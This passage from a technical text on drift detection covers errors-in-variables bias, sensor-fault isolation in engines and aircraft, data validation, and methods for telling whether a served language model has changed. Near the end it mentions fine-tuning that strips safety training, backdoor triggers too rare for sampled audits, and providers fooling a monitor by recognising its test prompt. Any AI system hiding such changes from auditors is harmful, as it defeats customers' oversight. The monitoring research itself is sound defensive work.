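The middle, cautious action is best for the next step alone. The last, bold action would be best if b were known to be 0.5, but because b is uncertain, its expected squared deviation is twice that of the cautious action. However, the bold action gives the controller more information about b. If the same deviation occurs again and the estimate is still 0.5, the expected squared deviation after the best correction is 0.24 following the bold action and 0.48 following the cautious one. Three such corrections offset the bold action's initial excess of 0.72, assuming that the controller learns nothing further in either case.

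A controller that considers only the next step can get stuck with an uncertain estimate of b, because greater uncertainty leads it to take smaller actions, which provide less information about b. An exact dual controller avoids this by accounting for every estimate it might hold in future, but there are too many possibilities to compute except in very small problems. Practical designs add a reward for information to the usual objective, as in the experiments event-triggered learning starts after an alarm.

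Feedback can also allow stronger probing. Without control, the motor's speed fluctuates with a standard deviation of 1.38. If safety requires the standard deviation to stay below 1.4, the random probing voltage can be only about 0.22 volts. A controller with k = 1.8 removes all the predictable fluctuation and allows 2.5 volts. Estimating b to a given precision then takes about 130 times fewer readings, though estimating a takes twice as many.

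Gustavsson and colleagues found the same pattern when they optimised experiments for a first-order plant under a limit on the output's variance. Feedback plus random probing did better than any experiment without feedback, except in a degenerate case. This is consistent with the finding that feedback raises the variance of estimates, because that finding holds for equal input power. The ideal controller depends on the parameters being estimated (here k = a/b), so they advise using whatever is known to reduce the output's fluctuations and then adding probing up to the permitted limit.

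In the hospital, the probing signal would be a random decision to withhold treatment. Estimating the untreated risk with a standard error of 5 percentage points would require withholding treatment from 96 patients whose forecast risk is 40 percent. About 19 of them would suffer a complication that the treatment would have prevented, so nobody should run this experiment with a treatment known to work.

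Sometimes less harmful variation already exists. Two hospitals may use different treatment thresholds, which acts as a second controller setting if their patients are comparable. Patients just below and just above a threshold have almost the same risk but receive different treatment, so comparing them shows the treatment's effect at that level of risk, though not at others. Where doctors don't know whether a treatment helps, a randomised trial is acceptable, and its untreated group provides data that the monitor can't get from ordinary care.

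## Sensor error that looks like drift

Regression can give the wrong slope for a healthy plant when a controller reacts to disturbances. A noisy input sensor can cause the same error even without feedback. If the noise level changes, the estimated slope changes too, and an operator may report concept drift even though the plant works as before.

### How noise flattens a slope

Suppose an outcome follows y = a·x₀ + noise, where x₀ is the true input, but the sensor records x = x₀ + e. The error e is unrelated to the true input and to the noise in y. Write X for the variance of the true input and N for the variance of the sensor error. The error doesn't change how the recorded input varies with the outcome, but it adds to the input's own variance:

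cov(x, y) = a·X

var(x) = X + N

Least squares divides the covariance by the variance, so

estimated slope = a · X / (X + N)

If the true input has variance X = 1, raising the sensor noise variance N from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers the estimated slope from 0.91 to 0.67 of its true value. The slope appears to fall by 27 percent, although no parameter has changed. A week in which the input varies less can have the same effect, even if the sensor is no worse than before. If N stays at 0.1 and X drops from 1 to 0.2, the estimate also falls to 0.67 of the true slope.

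When only the output is noisy, the estimate just becomes less precise. But in the motor, each measured speed is the output of one step and an input to the next, so sensor noise also biases the estimate. If the motor runs on constant voltage and its speed sensor develops noise with a standard deviation of 0.6, the estimate of a falls from 0.90 to 0.76, which looks like severe bearing wear.

With several inputs, noise in one sensor also distorts the coefficients of the others. Söderström (2006), in *Errors-in-variables methods in system identification*, gives the general formula for least squares. If S₀ is the covariance matrix of the true inputs and Sₑ that of the sensor errors, the estimate tends to

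ĉ = (S₀ + Sₑ)⁻¹ S₀ c

In the building with coefficients of 0.4 for the east wall and 1.4 for the west, suppose the wall temperatures each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.8. If the west thermometer develops noise with a variance of 0.5, the estimated coefficients become 1.05 for the east wall and 0.59 for the west, so the east wall seems to matter more.

The flattened slope is still the best one for predicting y from the noisy readings. A model trained on readings from a sensor with N = 0.1 should therefore have θ = 0.91·a, so a gap between θ and the physical coefficient is not by itself a sign of drift.

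### A family of equally good answers

Statisticians call this the *errors-in-variables* problem. For a straight line, Söderström counts five equations (two means, two variances and a covariance) and six unknowns (the slope, the intercept, the mean and variance of the true input, and the two noise variances). If the records give var(x) = 1.5, cov(x, y) = 1 and var(y) = 1.1, all these explanations fit equally well:

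| Slope | Variance of true input | Input noise | Output noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 1.50 | 0 | 0.43 |
| 0.80 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 1.10 | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0 |

If the signals are Gaussian, more data will not narrow the range of possible explanations. Söderström notes that other distributions carry extra information but warns that methods using it are slow and may be inaccurate.

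A dynamic system responds differently to slow and fast changes in its input, so its response depends on frequency. At each frequency, the data give three equations for four unknowns, which leaves one free number. A causal system cannot react to future inputs, and this constraint links the free numbers across frequencies. Independent sensor noise doesn't change the average lag between input and output, and in many causal systems the lags at all frequencies determine the response up to one constant factor. *Identification of scalar errors-in-variables models with dynamics* (1985) shows that a finite number of parameters describes every solution for a causal linear system, and that in some cases one parameter is enough.

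An operator can accept the whole range of slopes from cov(x, y)/var(x) to var(y)/cov(x, y), which can help distinguish added sensor noise from a real change in slope. Suppose the true slope is 1 and both noise variances are 0.1, which gives a range of 0.91 to 1.10. If the input noise variance rises to 0.5, the range widens to 0.67 to 1.10 and still includes 1. If the slope really falls by 27 percent, the range becomes 0.67 to 0.87, which excludes 1. The least-squares slope is 0.67 in both cases, so it can't distinguish them. Using the range reduces sensitivity, however, because many smaller slope changes leave 1 inside it.

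### What each remedy assumes

Getting a single answer requires an extra assumption, and for a monitor it matters whether that assumption still holds after the sensor changes. The table repeats the example with a true slope of 1. The input noise rises from 0.1 to 0.5 without the operator's knowledge, while the output noise stays at 0.1.

| Method | Assumption | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | No input noise | 0.91 | 0.67 |
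| Known noise ratio | Input and output noise are equal | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Bias compensation with a fixed value | Input noise is 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Instrumental variable | A second signal shares the true input but not the error | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Repeated experiments | The input's variance differs between experiments, but the slope and noise do not | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Bias compensation subtracts the noise variance from var(x) before dividing. With an outdated noise variance, the apparent fall is 29 percent, slightly worse than with no correction. Better versions use extra equations to estimate the noise variances from the same data. Söderström, Diversi and Soverini show in *A unified framework for EIV identification methods* that many such schemes are special cases of a single estimator. This estimator needs at least two more equations than least squares provides when the input and output errors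 are unrelated. Many of these schemes assume that successive errors are independent in both sensors, which Söderström calls less realistic.

An instrumental variable, which also recovers a heater's effect under feedback, makes it unnecessary to know the noise variances. If z is a second thermometer's reading, the slope is cov(z, y)/cov(z, x), and errors that the two thermometers don't share cancel out. An earlier reading from the same thermometer also works if the temperature persists from hour to hour but the error does not. Söderström rates the basic method as needing very little computation but having low accuracy, and maximum likelihood as very accurate but computationally demanding and liable to fail from a poor starting point. For detecting drift, a noisier estimate that doesn't rely on the sensor's noise level is probably the better choice.

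Repeated experiments estimate the slope from the differences between periods. Suppose the variance of the true input X is 1 in a quiet week and 3 in a busy one, and the variance of the sensor noise N is 0.5 in both. The covariance between the measured input and the output rises by 2, and so does the variance of the measured input, so the estimated slope is 1. But if the noise variance rises from 0.1 to 0.5 between the two weeks, the measured variance rises by 2.4, and the estimated slope falls to about 0.83.

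### Constant bias

Unlike noise, a constant bias shifts readings without scattering them. If a building has one thermometer and a cooling load of 1.8 kilowatts per degree, the load at a reading of 20 degrees is 36 kilowatts. If that load falls to 34.2 kilowatts, either the coefficient has dropped to 1.71 kilowatts per degree or the thermometer now reads 1 degree too high.

A Kalman filter can estimate the bias β as an extra state that normally stays constant:

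load = c·(x − β) + noise

The filter can distinguish the bias from a change in c if the temperature varies, just as running the motor at a second voltage made it possible to distinguish worn bearings from a biased speed sensor.

Now give the building a base load d for lighting and machines:

load = c·(x − β) + d + noise = c·x + (d − cβ) + noise

The data determine only d − cβ. A bias of 1 degree and a drop of 1.8 kilowatts in the base load give the same readings at every temperature, so no amount of excitation can separate them. Adding the bias to the filter as an extra state only adds a direction in which the filter's uncertainty never shrinks.

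A second thermometer in the same place can show that one of the two is biased, because the difference between their readings doesn't depend on c or d. A third shows which one by majority vote. Lévesque (1993), in *Fault Detection and Isolation for the Bluebird Test Bed Aircraft*, points out that duplicating sensors in an aircraft with hundreds of them is expensive, adds weight and takes up space. Voting fails if all three thermometers share an error, for instance because the sun now shines on them.

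### Slow drift and sudden failure

A sensor that drifts slowly is harder to detect, because any method that tracks gradual wear in the plant will also track the sensor's error. If the thermometer's error grows by 0.1 degrees a month, the estimated base load falls by 0.18 kilowatts a month, as it might if tenants were replacing old lamps. A second thermometer would reveal the drift within a month, because with reading noise of 0.1 degrees, the average difference over 100 paired readings has a standard error of 0.014 degrees. Without a second thermometer, the operator has to check the sensor against a known temperature from time to time.

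Sudden failures are usually easy to detect. Lévesque tested a bank of 14 filters on a simulated small aircraft. The bank detected all 13 "hard" failures, in which one of four actuators or nine sensors stopped working. Its results for subtler "soft" failures were inconclusive, with several false alarms. In one run, it missed a fault in the elevator and raised an alarm for the pitch-rate sensor instead. Even a dead sensor can go unnoticed if it reads zero while the true value is also near zero, so Lévesque added control inputs to move the aircraft.

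### Isolating a faulty sensor in a jet engine

In *Evaluation of an Enhanced Bank of Kalman Filters*, Kobayashi and Simon (2004) measured how large a sensor's bias must be before a monitor can identify that sensor as faulty. They simulated a commercial turbofan engine with seven sensors and ran eight filters. Seven of the filters each excluded a different sensor, so if one sensor was faulty, only the filter that excluded it should still predict well. The eighth used all the sensors and accounted for worn or damaged engine parts.

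The table gives the smallest positive bias that the system isolated at three power settings. All values are percentages of the sensor's normal reading at maximum power.

| Sensor | Noise (standard deviation) | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-pressure shaft speed | 0.25 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| High-pressure shaft speed | 0.25 | 4.7 | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| Compressor inlet pressure | 0.50 | 2.9 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
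| Compressor inlet temperature | 0.75 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Combustor inlet pressure | 0.50 | 3.2 | 5.1 | 6.7 |
| Combustor inlet temperature | 0.75 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| Low-pressure turbine inlet temperature | 0.75 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 3.2 |

The smallest bias that could be isolated is between 2.7 and 19 times the sensor's noise, so noise alone doesn't set the limit. The eighth filter was usually the last to cross its alarm threshold, because it could account for much of a sensor fault by adjusting its engine parameters. The engine has ten such parameters, but seven sensors can't determine that many, so the filter adjusts only six, and it can predict the readings well even when all six values are wrong.

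Kobayashi and Simon therefore also check how far the six parameters have moved. When the filter absorbs a sensor fault, the adjustments become too large, whereas real damage to components usually requires small ones. This is a sensible way to tell a sensor fault from damage when both fit the data equally well, but it relies on knowing how much damage is plausible, and no one has comparable knowledge about the weights of a neural network.

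The system raised no false alarms under its design conditions, but the margins were narrow. Depending on the power setting, the first threshold crossing came when the noise rose by more than 9 to 13 percent, or when all ten engine parameters shifted by more than 0.3 to 0.7 percent. Kobayashi and Simon propose re-estimating the engine's normal wear on the ground every few flights. If a sensor drifts slowly over the same period, that procedure could record the sensor's error as engine wear.

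Feedback through the engine's controller also made some sensor errors look like actuator faults. When the reading for high-pressure shaft speed or compressor inlet temperature was biased, the controller moved the engine's adjustable vanes far from their normal position. Correcting this required adding a state for the vanes to two of the filters. Above the highest setting in the table, the system still mistook a bias in the shaft-speed sensor for a component or actuator fault. The study also assumes that only one sensor fails at a time and that sensor and component faults never occur together.

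### The input the model received

A learned model that receives a reading of 21 degrees computes its output from 21, even if the true temperature is 20. If the monitor runs a stored copy of θ₀ on the same faulty reading, any difference between the two outputs must come from the parameters or the software. A test for parameter drift should therefore use the exact input that the model received.

The plant responds to the true temperature, but the monitor has only the sensor's reading, so the sensor's error inevitably affects its estimates of a and b. To account for that error, the monitor needs redundant sensors, an instrumental variable or some other assumption about the noise.

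Even the test of θ loses its advantage if the log doesn't match the model's input exactly. Suppose the log rounds temperatures to whole degrees. Rounding adds an error variance of about 1/12, so if the input variance is 1, an estimate of θ from logged inputs and outputs comes out 8 percent too small. Recomputing inputs later is also risky. ACM Queue's *The Morning Paper* gives the example of a running count of clicks, which has changed by the time someone requests it again. The operator should save inputs after all preprocessing, at the precision the model uses.

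### Noisy, missing and delayed outcomes

Any test for concept drift needs real outcomes, and these can be wrong too. Random errors in a measured outcome average out, but wrong yes-or-no labels do not. If a classifier is wrong with probability e and a label is wrong independently with probability r, the two disagree with probability

e·(1 − r) + (1 − e)·r

For a classifier that is wrong 10 percent of the time, a rise in the label error rate r from 2 to 8 percent increases the apparent error rate from 11.6 to 16.4 percent. Label errors could rise this way when a company hires new annotators. To check, the operator can have two annotators label the same cases independently. They should disagree on a fraction 2r(1 − r) of the cases, which is 3.9 percent at the old r and 14.7 percent at the new one. This check doesn't require the true labels, but it fails if both annotators make the same mistakes.

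Missing outcomes distort the measured error rate when their absence depends on whether the prediction was right. Suppose users confirm every correct answer and report every wrong one, and 10 percent are wrong. If half of the users who get correct answers stop responding, wrong answers make up 18 percent of the responses. An operator can detect this by tracking the response rate alongside the error rate.

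A delay in learning outcomes delays drift detection by at least as long. It can also distort early figures, because bad outcomes often arrive first. A default on a one-year loan may appear in the third month, while full repayment takes twelve. If a lender scores only the loans with known outcomes, recent loans will look much worse than they are. For a fair comparison, the lender can measure both this year's and last year's loans three months after they were issued.

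Shankar and Parameswaran (2021) propose approximating accuracy before labels arrive by using easily computed proxies to sort predictions into bins. An estimate that weights each bin's past accuracy by its current share of predictions can detect a shift towards harder cases, but not concept drift, because it assumes that accuracy within each bin has stayed the same.

### When a model learns from a faulty sensor

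Automatic updating can turn a sensor's error into real parameter drift. Hammond and colleagues' subset filter did this when it adjusted a network to predict a drifting flow sensor's false readings. The single-slope example shows why the damage can outlast the fault. The table gives the mean squared prediction error, excluding output noise, for a true slope of 1. The sensor's noise variance is 0.5 during the fault and 0.1 after the repair.

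| | Original model, θ = 0.91 | Model updated during the fault, θ = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|
| During the fault | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| After the repair | 0.09 | 0.16 |

The update improves the model's predictions while the sensor is faulty, so it passes a test on recent data. After the sensor is repaired, the updated model's error is 71 percent higher than the original model's.

*Moving Fast With Broken Data* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes the same cycle in models that Meta retrains every few hours or days. If an app release breaks the sound, features that record whether the sound is muted become wrong. Repairs often take longer than the interval between retrainings, so new versions of the model learn from the wrong values, and their performance suffers again once engineers fix the sound. Each new version has to pass a test on held-out data, but those data probably contain the same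 fault.

The proposed defence is to check the data before they reach the training process. Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues (2019), in *Data Validation for Machine Learning*, argue that data deserve the same care as the algorithm. Simple rules can check that a number has the right type or that an age is not negative, but they miss many faults. *Deequ data quality validation for machine learning pipelines* mentions accidental changes of scale and badly chosen default values for missing entries. For example, if a temperature feed switches from Celsius to Fahrenheit, every value may still look valid, but the retrained slope for temperature shrinks by a factor of 1.8.

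Stricter checks produce too many alarms. At Meta, engineers received a warning when the share of filled-in values for a feature fell by more than 30 percent, and they eventually silenced the warnings. With tens of thousands of features, something is almost always broken, usually without affecting accuracy. Blocking every suspicious update would leave an outdated model in service.

Shankar and colleagues' system, GATE, summarises each day's data in a set of statistics and compares them with those of individual earlier days, so that it doesn't flag a normal Monday just for differing from a Sunday. It groups features that vary together and monitors each group's average. An alarm counts as justified if a model retrained on that day's data then performs worse. In a case study with Instagram data, GATE's precision (the share of its alarms that were justified) was on average 2.1 times that of an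 earlier method. GATE therefore predicts whether an update will do harm, but doesn't determine whether a sensor is faulty or the world has changed.

Checks against recent data can miss slow sensor drift. Shankar and colleagues describe a simple rule that accepts a statistic if it lies within z standard deviations of its average over the past seven days. If the statistic rises by the same amount δ every day, today's value is 4δ above that average, and the standard deviation of the seven values is 2δ. The distance is always two standard deviations, so with z = 3 the drift alone never causes an alarm, however large δ is. A fixed range set at evaluation time would catch the drift, but would also raise alarms as normal use changes.

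Data checks will therefore miss some faults, and the operator needs a way to undo what the model has learned from them. Restoring the version from before the fault removes the bad update, but also everything the model has correctly learned since. If the operator has kept the raw data and knows when the sensor failed, she can retrain the restored version on the data collected since, leaving out the faulty readings.

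## Detecting changed language models from their outputs

A customer who uses a language model through a provider's API (the interface through which software sends prompts and receives answers) can't compare the model's weights with θ₀ or restore an earlier version. She can't estimate the weights either. Even if every request returned 20 exact and unrelated numbers, determining 8 billion weights would take at least 400 million requests, and the network's symmetries would still leave some weights undetermined. She can instead test whether the service still gives each answer with the same probability as before.

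Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) turn this into a statistical test in *Model Equality Testing*. Let P(y|x) be the probability that the reference model answers prompt x with text y, and Q(y|x) the same probability for the service. The hypothesis of no change is that P = Q on the chosen prompts. The reference can be published weights that the customer runs herself, or the same service at an earlier date. Because the comparison uses no real outcomes, concept drift cannot set off an alarm, but a change in the system prompt, software or hardware can.

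### Comparing samples of text

With a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and answers of 50 tokens, the same answer rarely occurs twice, so counting exact matches reveals little. Gao and colleagues instead count the positions where two answers have the same token. They average this count over pairs of answers from the reference, add the average over pairs from the service, and subtract twice the average over pairs with one answer from each. The result is close to zero when the two distributions agree.

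With 25 prompts, ten answers to each and a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the test had a median probability of 77.4 percent of detecting quantised or watermarked models. (A watermark is a slight bias in word choice that lets a provider recognise its own text.) It was much worse at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 *endpoints*, each a particular model served by a particular provider, that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had released, some by more than an entirely different model would. Each audit cost less than a dollar, but running one every hour would be expensive.

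### Why identical requests give different numbers

A served model can return different numbers for the same prompt even when the model hasn't changed, so sending one prompt every hour and looking for any difference in the reply would be cheaper but unreliable. Some of this variation is deliberate. The model computes a score, called a *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary, converts the logits into probabilities and uses them to draw the next token at random. A setting called *temperature* controls how strongly the draw favours the tokens with the highest logits.

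The logits also fluctuate. A server processes many customers' requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the chip adds and rounds numbers. Successive requests may also reach different chips. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" to GPT-4.1 for two weeks. The log probabilities of the tokens fluctuated around stable averages, so a monitor has to compare averages.

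### Log-probability tracking

Some APIs return the log-probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens along with the answer. Chauvin and colleagues use them as follows.

1. Send "x" to the service ten times at the reference date and ten times now, asking for one token of output each time.
2. List every token that appears in any of the 20 replies. If a token is missing from a reply, give it the lowest log-probability in that reply.
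3. Average each token's log-probability over the ten earlier replies and over the ten later ones.
4. Take the absolute difference for each token and average these differences to get a single number, S.
5. Shuffle the 20 replies into two random groups of ten many times, and recompute S each time. The share of shuffles with an S at least as large as the real one is the p-value.

Here is a made-up example with three tokens.

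| Token | Average before | Average now | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.10 | −0.16 | 0.06 |
| B | −2.90 | −2.60 | 0.30 |
| C | −3.70 | −3.61 | 0.09 |

S is 0.15. If only 4 of 1,000 shuffles give 0.15 or more, the p-value is 0.004. Shuffling assumes nothing about the shape of the noise, but it does assume that the replies are interchangeable if the model has not changed. A server that is busier by day than at night could violate this assumption.

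Log-probabilities are much more informative than the tokens alone. If a token's probability falls from 90.5 to 85.2 percent, detecting the change at three standard errors by counting how often it appears would take about 690 answers from before the change and 690 from after. If the token's log-probability fluctuates with a standard deviation of 0.03, the same change measures 4.5 standard errors with only ten answers from before and ten from after.

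### The TinyChange benchmark

To measure sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues built TinyChange, a set of 58 altered versions of each of five open models with 0.5 billion to 8 billion weights. Ten versions come from ordinary fine-tuning on 1 to 512 examples, and ten from low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA), which trains small add-on matrices. Another 22 have between about a thousandth and all of their weights set to zero, and the remaining 16 have random noise added to every weight.

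The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that comparing the original model with an altered one produces a larger statistic than comparing the original with itself. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | AUC (95% interval) | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
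| Model equality testing | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

Log-probability tracking is clearly cheaper, but its overall lead in accuracy over the algebra questions is small compared with the intervals. Its advantage is clearer for small changes. When weights are set to zero, model equality testing reaches an AUC of 0.9 only once half of them are gone, compared with a sixteenth for the algebra questions and a thousandth or less for log-probability tracking. TinyChange contains no quantised or substituted models, which Gao and colleagues mainly designed their test to catch. The yearly costs assume one pass through the prompts per hour. At that rate, the ten new replies for a full test take ten hours to collect. Running a full test every hour would cost about $1.40 a year.

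Low-rank fine-tuning was hard to detect with every method. In the smallest model, 256 steps of it moved the weights about as far as one step of ordinary fine-tuning. Chauvin and colleagues explain that an update confined to few directions is necessarily smaller than the full update it approximates. The low learning rate, one in a million, probably matters too. Another team used a rate 200 times higher to remove the safety training from three models by low-rank fine-tuning, and an update that strong would presumably be easier to detect.

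### The watch on 189 endpoints

Chauvin and colleagues also queried 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected models with openly published weights, which customers might expect to be the most stable. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

Nobody knows how many of the 37 suspected changes were real. When Chauvin and colleagues asked providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not answer, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. In one case the tokens changed but their probabilities did not, which suggests a superficial change in the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens.

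The alarm rule was also far less sensitive than the laboratory test. It compared each window of 24 samples with the next, and required S to exceed 1.0 and to lie 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means that a typical token's probability has changed by a factor of 2.7, so the change in the three-token example would not have triggered the alarm. Comparing neighbouring windows also misses gradual drift. Log-probabilities that each moved by 0.05 a day would move by 6 in four months without triggering it.

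The method needs log-probabilities, but only 23 percent of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers, return them.

### Prompts on the border

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, remove that requirement with *border inputs*, which are prompts for which two tokens are almost tied as the most likely answer. If the leading token's logit exceeds the runner-up's by g and the temperature is T, the leader's probability between the two is

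p = 1 / (1 + e^(−g/T))

Suppose a small change in the weights raises g by 0.02.

| Temperature | p if the tokens were tied | p if g was 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% → 50.5% | 62.2% → 62.7% |
| 0.1 | 50% → 55% | 99.3% → 99.5% |
| 0.01 | 50% → 88% | 100% → 100% |

At low temperature, a change in the model is easy to detect on a prompt where the top two tokens are tied, but almost impossible to detect where one has a clear lead. Each answer carries Fisher information p(1 − p)/T² about the logit gap g, where p is the probability of one of the two tokens. At a tie this equals 1/(4T²), which grows without limit as T falls. With any clear lead, p(1 − p) shrinks faster than T², so the information goes to zero. The paper proves more generally that almost every direction of weight change becomes detectable on a tied prompt, so a customer who chooses such prompts provides excitation for nearly all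 parameter changes.

A tester can find prompts where the model's top tokens are tied or nearly tied without knowing anything about the model. She sends many one-token prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that give more than one answer. Three tries miss a quarter of perfect ties, while two would miss half. Exact ties should almost never occur, and at temperature zero a server should always pick the top token. Chauvin and colleagues attribute the ties they found to rounding and to fluctuations in served models. If a provider removed those fluctuations, this search would find nothing at temperature zero, but a single changed token would then prove that something had changed.

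To monitor the service, she samples each border prompt 50 times as a reference and a few times at each later check. The paper's theory suggests raising an alarm whenever a token appears in only one of the two sets. With only three new samples, that rule would raise too many false alarms to be useful on its own, because an unchanged 50–50 prompt gives three identical answers a quarter of the time. The experiments instead used five prompts and averaged their *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in token frequencies.

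On an extended version of the TinyChange benchmark with nine models, the border-input method reached an AUC of 0.90 at $2.20 a year for a full check every hour. Model equality testing at temperature zero reached only 0.61 at that price, and reaching 0.88 cost $67 a year. The border-input method had an AUC of 0.87 for detecting a single step of ordinary fine-tuning.

A search found border inputs for 78 percent of 131 commercial endpoints. It failed for two that hide the model's reasoning, because the customer can't see the first token the model produces. In an earlier search, Anthropic's own endpoint for Claude Sonnet 4.5 yielded 50 border inputs, while Amazon's endpoint for the same model yielded none in almost 15,000 requests. Border inputs stop working once the model changes, so the customer then has to find new ones.

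In a 23-day trial that checked 53 endpoints daily, the average distance rose above 0.5 and stayed there for eight of them. Together AI's changelog confirms one of these changes, showing that the provider had redirected requests for a 7-billion-weight Mistral model to a different one with 14 billion weights. The threshold probably detects such replacements more readily than small updates, because the distance is exactly 0.5 when a prompt that used to produce two tokens equally often now produces only one of them, and 1 when the model answers with new tokens.

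### Auditing one behaviour

These tests respond to any change, but a regulator may care only about whether a certified model has become more toxic. Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, use a scoring program that rates each answer between 0 and 1 for the chosen behaviour. The auditor sends each prompt to the original and the current model and obtains two scores, b and b′. A small neural network φ, trained only on earlier prompts, then places a bet on how they differ. The auditor's wealth starts at 1, and each prompt multiplies it by

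(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε

where ε is the tolerance. With ε = 0 and unchanged behaviour, the bets are fair, so the probability that the wealth *ever* reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The auditor can check after every prompt and stop whenever she likes. A CUSUM, by contrast, controls only the average time between false alarms.

Suppose answers are either toxic or not, and the toxic share has risen from 5 to 15 percent. A network that assigns −0.25 to toxic answers and +0.25 to the rest multiplies the wealth by 1.5 when only the current model's answer is toxic, and by 0.5 when only the original's is. The wealth then grows by about 2.9 percent per prompt and reaches 20 after roughly 106 prompts. A real network needs more prompts because it must first learn how to bet.

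The tolerance ε allows small differences by setting a limit on the *neural net distance*, the largest average of φ(b) − φ(b′) that any permitted network can achieve. This distance is 0.05 here if φ must stay within ±0.25. Raising ε to 0.02 increases the number of prompts to about 360. At 0.03, the wealth shrinks on average even though the true distance is still above the tolerance. Richter and colleagues claim that the test eventually detects any change larger than ε if the network learns well enough. This can't hold for changes just above ε, because their proof treats the average bet and the average logarithm of the wealth's growth as interchangeable, but the logarithm is always smaller. This error doesn't affect the limit on false alarms.

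A positive tolerance also makes the test slow to detect a change after a quiet period. With ε = 0.0072, a value from one of the experiments, 1,000 uneventful prompts reduce the wealth to about 1/1,300, and detecting a later change then takes more than three times the usual evidence. A model bank without a probability floor has the same problem. The auditor can restart the test, but each restart adds another 5 percent chance of a false alarm.

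In the toxicity experiments, Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three models with 7 or 8 billion weights, saving ten versions of each along the way. Even for the Llama versions closest to the original, the test detected almost 80 percent of the changes within 2,000 prompts, with false alarms below 5 percent. Training Llama on each of five sets of unrelated tasks also made it more toxic. One of those sets, which included code description and stereotype detection, changed it more than training meant to make it refuse less.

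In the translation experiments, the test's results depended heavily on ε, which Richter and colleagues set to the distance produced by adding worked examples to the prompt. For an 8-billion-weight Llama, ε was 0.0072, and the test distinguished the model from a better translation model in nearly every run after 100 prompts. For the 70-billion-weight version, the same procedure gave an ε of 0.0604, and the test did not detect a difference between it and a model whose average translation score was 55 percent higher.

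### Alarms without drift, and drift without alarms

Customers can't tell from most of these alarms whether θ has changed. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, sent 800 short requests every hour to a model they hosted themselves and then made five kinds of change. Replacing or quantising the model set off an alarm at the next check, but so did swapping the software that runs it, which doesn't alter the weights. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0.6, which doesn't alter them either, set off an alarm after 18 checks. In December 2025 their monitor raised an alarm for the provider Parasail, which confirmed that a machine had failed and that it had moved to another hardware supplier. Nearly every check of another provider, DeepInfra, raised an alarm in November, which suggests constantly varying infrastructure more than a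 new model every few hours.

Changing the system prompt can also change a model's outputs. In 2025, altered system prompts reached users of xAI's Grok on the platform X three times. An output test might have detected these changes, and users would have wanted to know about them, but the model's weights had not changed.

A customer of an open model can narrow down the cause of a change in outputs by running the released weights on several kinds of chips and software. If the service's outputs fall outside the range of these runs, different weights or a hidden prompt become more likely causes. With a closed model, the customer has to rely on the provider's explanation.

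Passing a test is also weak evidence that a model is unchanged. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applies model equality testing to "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. It warns that a service that passes may still not be faithfully providing the model it claims to offer, because the test covers only the sampled prompts. If a hidden trigger makes a model misbehave on one prompt in a million, 25 random prompts have a 1 in 40,000 chance of including such a prompt. Richter and colleagues state that their audit is not designed to catch such backdoors.

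Log-probability tracking with a single prompt, such as "x", might detect a change aimed at other prompts, because ordinary fine-tuning shifts nearly all the weights. Gao and colleagues, for example, could detect training on computer code from a model's continuations of Wikipedia articles. A low-rank update would leave a fainter trace. A router that sends only certain other requests to a different model would leave none, and a dishonest provider could recognise the test prompt and answer it with the old model. Adding prompts from the customer's own work makes the test harder to recognise and also checks the answers the customer depends on.

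### Filters and model banks for served models

*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes reducing a language model's workflow to a sequence of numbers and applying classical change detection to it. None of the detectors described above uses a CUSUM, a Kalman filter or a model bank for this, although Chauvin and colleagues mention CUSUM as something to explore. It is unclear whether anyone has tried the other two on a commercial API.

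A CUSUM looks like the easiest improvement. It would need a threshold of about 14.3 to guarantee an average of at least a year between false alarms across all 189 endpoints. With that threshold, it would detect a shift of one standard deviation in an hourly log-probability after about 29 hours, and because its reference is fixed, it would also accumulate evidence of slow drift. These figures assume independent noise, but daily changes in server load would make the noise correlated. A Kalman filter could help by estimating and subtracting the daily cycle. Its state would be a few output averages rather than the model parameters θ.

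A model bank could address the harder problem of identifying what caused an alarm. For an open model, the customer could record log-probabilities from the original weights, an 8-bit copy, another chip and a different system prompt, and treat each record as a hypothesis. If two hypotheses predict values that differ by half a standard deviation of the noise, it takes about 37 readings, or a day and a half of hourly requests, to go from even odds to 99 percent probability for the correct one. Leshin and colleagues similarly identify which provider is serving a model by finding the most similar stored fingerprint, but they don't compute probabilities or update them over time. As with any model bank, the customer would also have to check the prediction errors of the most probable hypothesis. She could not build such a bank for a closed model because she cannot run its variants.

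## Adaptive models in aircraft and medicine

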